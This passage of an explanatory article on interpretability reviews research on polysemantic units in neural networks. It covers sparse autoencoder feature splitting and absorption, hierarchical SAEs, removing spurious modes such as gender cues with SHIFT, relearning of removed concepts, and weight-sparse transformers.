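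This explanation doesn't work for every feature. Feature 5132 in the smaller SAE was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Its published description is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form, but a feature that fires this often can't be detecting one spelling.

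### The features that contribute most

Zhang and Wang argue that an SAE should provide "atomic interpretable units", with a one-to-one match between features and concepts. They evaluate more than 600 SAEs of seven types, paying special attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation on an input. Even in dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation.

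For each sampled feature, a language model wrote an explanation from strongly activating examples. A judge then used the explanation to rank three new texts by how strongly they activated the feature, with one text each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. An explanation that misses a mode does worse on this test, but only if the three texts include an example of that mode.

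The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was 5 to 6 percentage points in the two non-hierarchical types of SAE that directly limit the number of active features, and 1.1 points in standard ReLU SAEs. In two of the seven types, the dominant features scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

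The difference is small, and the test doesn't count modes. A low score could also mean that the explanation was poor or that the judge misunderstood it. However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern without a language model. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, the dominant features were less likely to fire within a single concept. Their evaluation is reasonable evidence that the features people rely on most are somewhat less specific to one concept than average.

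### Feature splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, a mode of an existing feature may get its own feature. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this "feature splitting".

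The distinction between letters and digits was useful to the model because its tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit. The larger SAE separated modes that lead to different predictions.

Sometimes the separated features have nearly the same effect. In an SAE for another small language model, Zhang and Wang found one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "my" and "whose". In a sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made "aim" more likely as the next word. Each feature has a narrower set of inputs than a combined one would, but a researcher who looked at only one would miss part of the function they share.

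Splitting can also leave a gap in the general feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fired on variants of "short" instead.

Feature 1085 also supplied the information about the first letter. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's did, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly. Silencing it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the "starts with S" component was first removed from its direction.

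The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. If both features fire on "short", the total activity is 2. If the "short" feature's direction combines the two, it can reconstruct the activations alone with an activity of 1.41, as long as the general feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. (*HiPACE* uses the word for something different, the replacement of specific features by a shared one.)

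Absorption can be reproduced with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's general feature stopped firing whenever both were present, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

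After absorption, feature 6510 has one fewer mode, but it is a worse detector because it fails to fire on some words that start with S. Someone who checked only the words on which it fires would find almost nothing wrong, because nearly all of them might start with S. For a feature meant to detect deception, such misses could matter more than an occasional false alarm.

### There is no canonical dictionary size

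Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether increasing the dictionary's size leads to a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features.

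One study compared two SAEs by inserting features from the larger one into the smaller one. A feature carried new information if it reduced the reconstruction error, and duplicated something already there if it increased the error. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted fairly well which would happen, so the study counted features below a cutoff of 0.7 as new. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

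The larger SAEs had a different problem, which was that their features could be partly broken down into other features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature may contain something that its parts don't capture.

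The sparsity penalty alone can produce combinations like this. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each image activates two of them. A dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per image. The larger dictionary is sparser even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

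The number of modes counted with an SAE can depend on its dictionary. Suppose a downstream unit fires for anything blue. In the six-feature dictionary, its activation always comes from the "blue" feature, so clustering its contribution vectors gives one mode. In the nine-feature dictionary, its activation comes from "blue circle", "blue square" or "blue triangle", which gives three modes, even though the unit and the images are the same. A count is therefore meaningful only for a stated dictionary, and comparing two units requires using the same dictionary for both.

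Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist and might be found another way.

### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to make general features more likely to keep firing. Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features in a fixed order. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested dictionaries. The total error was the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

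Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 features and the "short" feature comes later. If the general feature did not fire on the word "short", the smallest dictionary could not represent the word's first letter, and its squared error would rise by 1. Training therefore favors firing the general feature, and the later feature adds only what is specific to "short".

The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE that has the same average of 40 active features per token.

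| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the layer reproduced | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train, and its reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected if merging and absorption help an SAE to be both sparse and accurate. Most of the other measures improved or stayed stable as its dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, whereas other SAEs often got worse. This is good evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective and that researchers can reduce it. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond first letters, which are unusually easy to check.

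The nested objective doesn't solve the other problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the objective doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. In Zhang and Wang's evaluation, the dominant features of Matryoshka SAEs scored 61.6% and the others about 65.6%, a larger gap than the overall average. The early features have to cover a lot with a small dictionary, which may be why they are harder to explain.

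In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the features. Each specific feature has a general parent feature and can fire only when its parent does. Training also requires the general features to reconstruct the activations without the specific ones. They report that this finds many more genuine pairs of general and specific features than earlier SAEs, and that it matches or improves on them in absorption and splitting.

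Even so, one of their features shows how a second mode can remain at low values. It fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays", but also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A feature for political words looks like its child, because the time feature is always active when the political one is. Requiring a parent to be active could encourage this kind of weak firing. Cao and colleagues detect such false pairs by checking whether the parent's direction helps to reconstruct the child's concept. The time feature fires on the political words, but its direction contributes little to reconstructing them.

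## Can modes be removed, or prevented in training?

We can remove a mode from a trained unit by setting the weights that carry it to zero. In the best-documented case, removing a set of unwanted features and retraining the final layer raised a classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 18% to 93%. But further training can rebuild a deleted mode. Researchers have also trained networks to form fewer modes, but so far these networks have either needed far more computing power or kept some unwanted modes in their weaker activations.

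For the cat-and-car unit, the edit changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2). The cat still gives 2.2, but the car now gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The edit keeps the whole bias, so the cat's value doesn't rise as it did when we deleted DUNE's car subunit. The edit removes only the mode we knew about. The wire fence still gives 2.2 because it acts through the edge weight, which is unchanged.

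### What later layers lose

Later layers may have been using the car mode. Call the cat-and-car unit u, and suppose that another unit in the same layer, v, gives 2.2 for a car or a dog and 0 for a cat. Two units in the next layer combine them:

| Unit in the next layer | Cat | Dog | Car before the edit | Car after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car detector, ReLU(u + v − 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
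| Dog detector, ReLU(v − u) | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The car detector stops working, even though v still responds to cars. The dog detector relied on u's response to cars to rule them out, so deleting that mode from u makes the dog detector fire for cars, a mode it didn't have before.

Larger edits can cause similar damage in real networks. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), pruning 30% of the neurons in GPT-2 left all 26 attention heads of a well-studied circuit intact. But an SAE trained on the original model reconstructed layer 1's activations with over 350 times its usual error, so the heads received very different inputs.

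An edit can also do less damage than expected. Researchers call this self-repair, because other components seem to compensate for the missing one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation for many cases. Suppose u adds 2.2 to an output when the input is a car, while another component always subtracts half of whatever u adds. Deleting the car mode removes both the 2.2 and the 1.1 subtraction, so the output falls by only 1.1. Half of the damage seems to have been repaired, although nothing in the network has adapted.

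Ahmad and colleagues tested whether components respond to a removed signal along a straight line with a fixed slope, as this explanation predicts. In four language models, 68 of 81 downstream directions responded this way, as did seven of the ten attention heads they could test in a GPT-2 circuit. All seven heads opposed the signal. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the response also depended on which circuit was missing. Removing the right three heads identified the backup heads with an AUC of about 0.94, but removing other sets of three, which did similar damage, gave 0.40. Both results suggest that the effect of deleting a mode depends on connections that were already there, so researchers need to measure it at the network's output as well as at the edited unit.

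The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the activations associated with a visual cue, one layer at a time, with activations from an image that lacks the cue. If the replacement is made in too late a layer, the cue can still affect the classifier's decision because its influence has already spread. Evidence can also be spread over several features in one layer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing eight selected SAE features one at a time never changed the predicted class.

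The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether we can safely delete it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrites a one-layer language model as direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the prediction loss by 0.01, while removing 85% increased it by 0.1. In our unit too, the fence activates the unit through the edge weight, which is the smallest of the five.

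### Removing gender cues from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) removed an unwanted mode from a classifier meant to identify professions from short biographies. They made the task as hard as possible by training the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so cues about either one could drive the output.

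Their procedure, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model, using only the ambiguous biographies.
2. Estimate how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Look at the texts that activate each of these features and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
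4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies, with those features still at zero.

Step 2 gave 67 features for the small model Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant. One of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in the model, so removing a feature subtracted only that feature's contribution.

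The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
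|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
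| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers mostly detected gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of this dependence, but in Gemma it also damaged the response to profession, leaving accuracy on the worst group at 50.0%. Retraining repaired the damage and worked almost as well as training on balanced labels. In the retraining data, gender still predicted the labels as well as profession did, so the classifier would probably have used any gender information that was still easy to read, but its accuracy at predicting gender stayed close to 50%.

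Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so SHIFT's choice of features mattered. On Gemma, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concepts, did better than SHIFT before retraining but worse afterwards. On Pythia, removing features chosen by human judgement worked better than removing features chosen with the balanced labels, with 76.0% accuracy on the worst group compared with 62.9%.

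Removing neurons worked much less well, even when balanced labels guided the choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most responsible for detecting gender also helped to detect profession, so deleting them removed both modes. The number of neurons removed may also have been too small. Removing 43 from Gemma didn't reduce its gender score at all, which suggests that the gender signal was spread over many more.

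SHIFT requires no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, but someone has to recognise the irrelevant features. Gender is easy to spot in a list of biographies. A person could miss a subtler cue, or a feature that mixes a relevant mode with an irrelevant one.

If researchers have examples of the spurious cue, they can look directly for the weights that carry it. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats the cue as a hidden class within the real one. For the hummingbird classifier, the hidden class would be the bird feeder. The method trains a copy of the classifier to recognise the cue as a separate class, uses the copy to find the connection that carries the cue, then weakens or removes that connection in the original.

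### Does a removed mode come back?

Marks and colleagues retrained only the final linear classifier and kept the unwanted features at zero. The language model itself didn't change, so it couldn't relearn the gender features elsewhere. Fine-tuning the whole model would be a harder test.

Further training could restore a removed mode, as the cat-and-car unit shows. Training changes the headlight weight in proportion to the headlight activation and the error signal that passes through the unit. After the edit, a car alone gives a sum of −0.8, and a ReLU passes no error signal when its sum is negative. Photographs of cars alone therefore can't restore the weight, but photographs of a cat sitting on a car could, because they still activate the unit. We could prevent that by holding the two weights at zero throughout training. But other units that already respond weakly to cars would still receive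 an error signal, and training could strengthen their response instead.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) observed this kind of rerouting in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names. When they set the weights of the top half to zero, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. They then retrained the model on the same task, and the score rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

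The place-name concept had moved towards earlier layers. It reappeared in neurons that had originally responded to similar concepts, and these neurons often kept their old meaning too. Removing the concept from some neurons had therefore added modes to others.

This was a severe edit followed by training that directly rewarded relearning, so it doesn't show how quickly unrelated training would undo a small edit. The ranking may also have missed important neurons. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons.

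More recently, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether an edit gives the same result when repeated with a different SAE. Li trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the output as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the layer and dictionary size. Features that look equivalent can therefore have different effects when removed. SHIFT removes dozens of features at once, which may average out some of these differences, but a SHIFT result from one SAE might not hold for another.

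### Training for fewer modes

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that a change in training can make neurons more monosemantic without hurting performance when there are more neurons than features. The network received 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, compressed into 64 numbers. It had to recover the original features using a layer of up to a few thousand ReLU neurons.

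With 1,024 neurons, training at different learning rates produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the best of these networks, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron fired at first, but a small penalty on the biases pulled them towards zero until neurons began to activate and could learn. This reliably produced highly monosemantic networks.

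A negative bias helps by acting as a threshold. Suppose a neuron points in the direction of one feature and gets an input of 1 from it. The other 511 features point in random directions in 64 dimensions, so each typically gives an input of about 0.125, positive or negative. With no bias, the neuron responds weakly to about half of them. When we test the features one at a time, these small responses add up to about 25, so the intended feature accounts for only 4% of the total. A bias of −0.5 removes almost all of the small responses and reduces the response to the intended feature to 0.5.

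Even the best networks kept about 64 polysemantic neurons, as many as there were input dimensions. Together, these neurons adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs. A second task, computing absolute values, needed further changes to the training settings. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation, and a simple attempt to reduce that computation by making the networks sparse increased the loss significantly. Real language models probably have many more features than neurons, so a better starting bias alone wouldn't be enough.

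Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in full language models instead. Their SoLU function multiplies each neuron's value by its share of a softmax over the layer, so that large values suppress small ones:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The values (4, 0, 0, 0) stay at roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks.

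On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the values to a fixed spread. Judges who didn't know which model each neuron came from then checked whether its strongest activations fitted a single description. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that did rose from about 35% to 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

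The normalisation seems to have allowed superposition to return. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalisation then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the feature that SoLU suppressed becomes as large as the other one.

One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". In an informal check of about a thousand examples, unrelated text was much more common among its weak activations after normalisation than before. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it covered only strong activations. SoLU made the strongest mode of many neurons easier to identify, but the neurons may have kept other, weaker modes.

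### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units in language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at many points in the network.

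A unit with fewer incoming connections should have fewer modes. The simplified cat-and-car unit has four upstream parts and fires for any of the six pairs they form. If it had only two incoming weights, only one pair would remain. The upstream units could still have several modes of their own, so the restriction has to apply throughout the network.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else in the model at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss.

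For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match dense models in efficiency. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with the same number of layers and the same width as most of Gao and colleagues' models, but sets at most 90% of the weights to zero.

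A unit in a small circuit can still have more than one mode. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. The others may matter for different inputs. Gao and colleagues found that some units had a single meaning across all the training data and others didn't, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

The search can also find a circuit that the original model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two language tasks and, less clearly, on a third. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name also worked. Many of the resulting circuits did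 this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on those prompts, so it must have been using the first name.

Some units responded to different inputs once Drori removed the rest of the network. One responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the extracted circuit. Drori set the removed units to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the original model. The results are therefore a reason for caution about using circuit size as a measure, and they don't establish whether sparse training itself reduces the number of modes.

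In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights on text like the models' training data instead of on one task. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text and keep working on new text.

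By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained with the same architecture and data. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one, which is good evidence that sparse training leads to more weights with a single role. The weights without a reliable description don't necessarily have several roles, because many have effects too small to measure well.

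Special training may also be less necessary than these comparisons suggest. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary dense models are as sparse when described in terms of neurons as when described in terms of SAE features. Gao and colleagues made some progress in using sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from a dense model's activations. When they changed one unit in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type.

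### Which modes should go?

Many features need more than one mode. A dog-head detector should fire whether the head faces left or right, and removing either mode would make it miss dogs. Combining both modes in one unit also saves connections. If 100 breed detectors use the presence of a dog's head as an input, one combined unit needs 100 weights to connect to them, while separate left and right units would need 200.

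Weight-sparse training can produce neurons with more than one mode, even though it makes connections scarce. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron has two modes, firing for both single and double quotes. Both modes are useful because the model uses this neuron to find where the string began. Another neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and the model uses it to decide how to close the string.

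Aiming for the fewest modes would also reward bad features. A unit that never fires has no modes. We could raise a detector's threshold until only one perfect pattern activated it, but it would then miss most real examples. Feature absorption similarly causes SAE features such as "starts with S" to miss some of the examples they should detect.

A more sensible goal is to reduce the number of unrelated and spurious modes. Splitting the unit may be enough for unrelated modes, such as cats and cars, because later layers can often separate them. A spurious mode, such as the bird feeder in the hummingbird classifier, has to be removed.

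Whether a mode is spurious depends on the task. Gender features are irrelevant to a person's profession, but a language model needs them to choose between "he" and "she", so it makes sense to remove them for the profession classifier and keep them for general use. The clearest test of an edit uses inputs where the cue points to the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors. A successful edit to the hummingbird classifier would stop it from labelling an empty feeder as a hummingbird, but it would still recognise hummingbirds in flight, on a branch and at a feeder.
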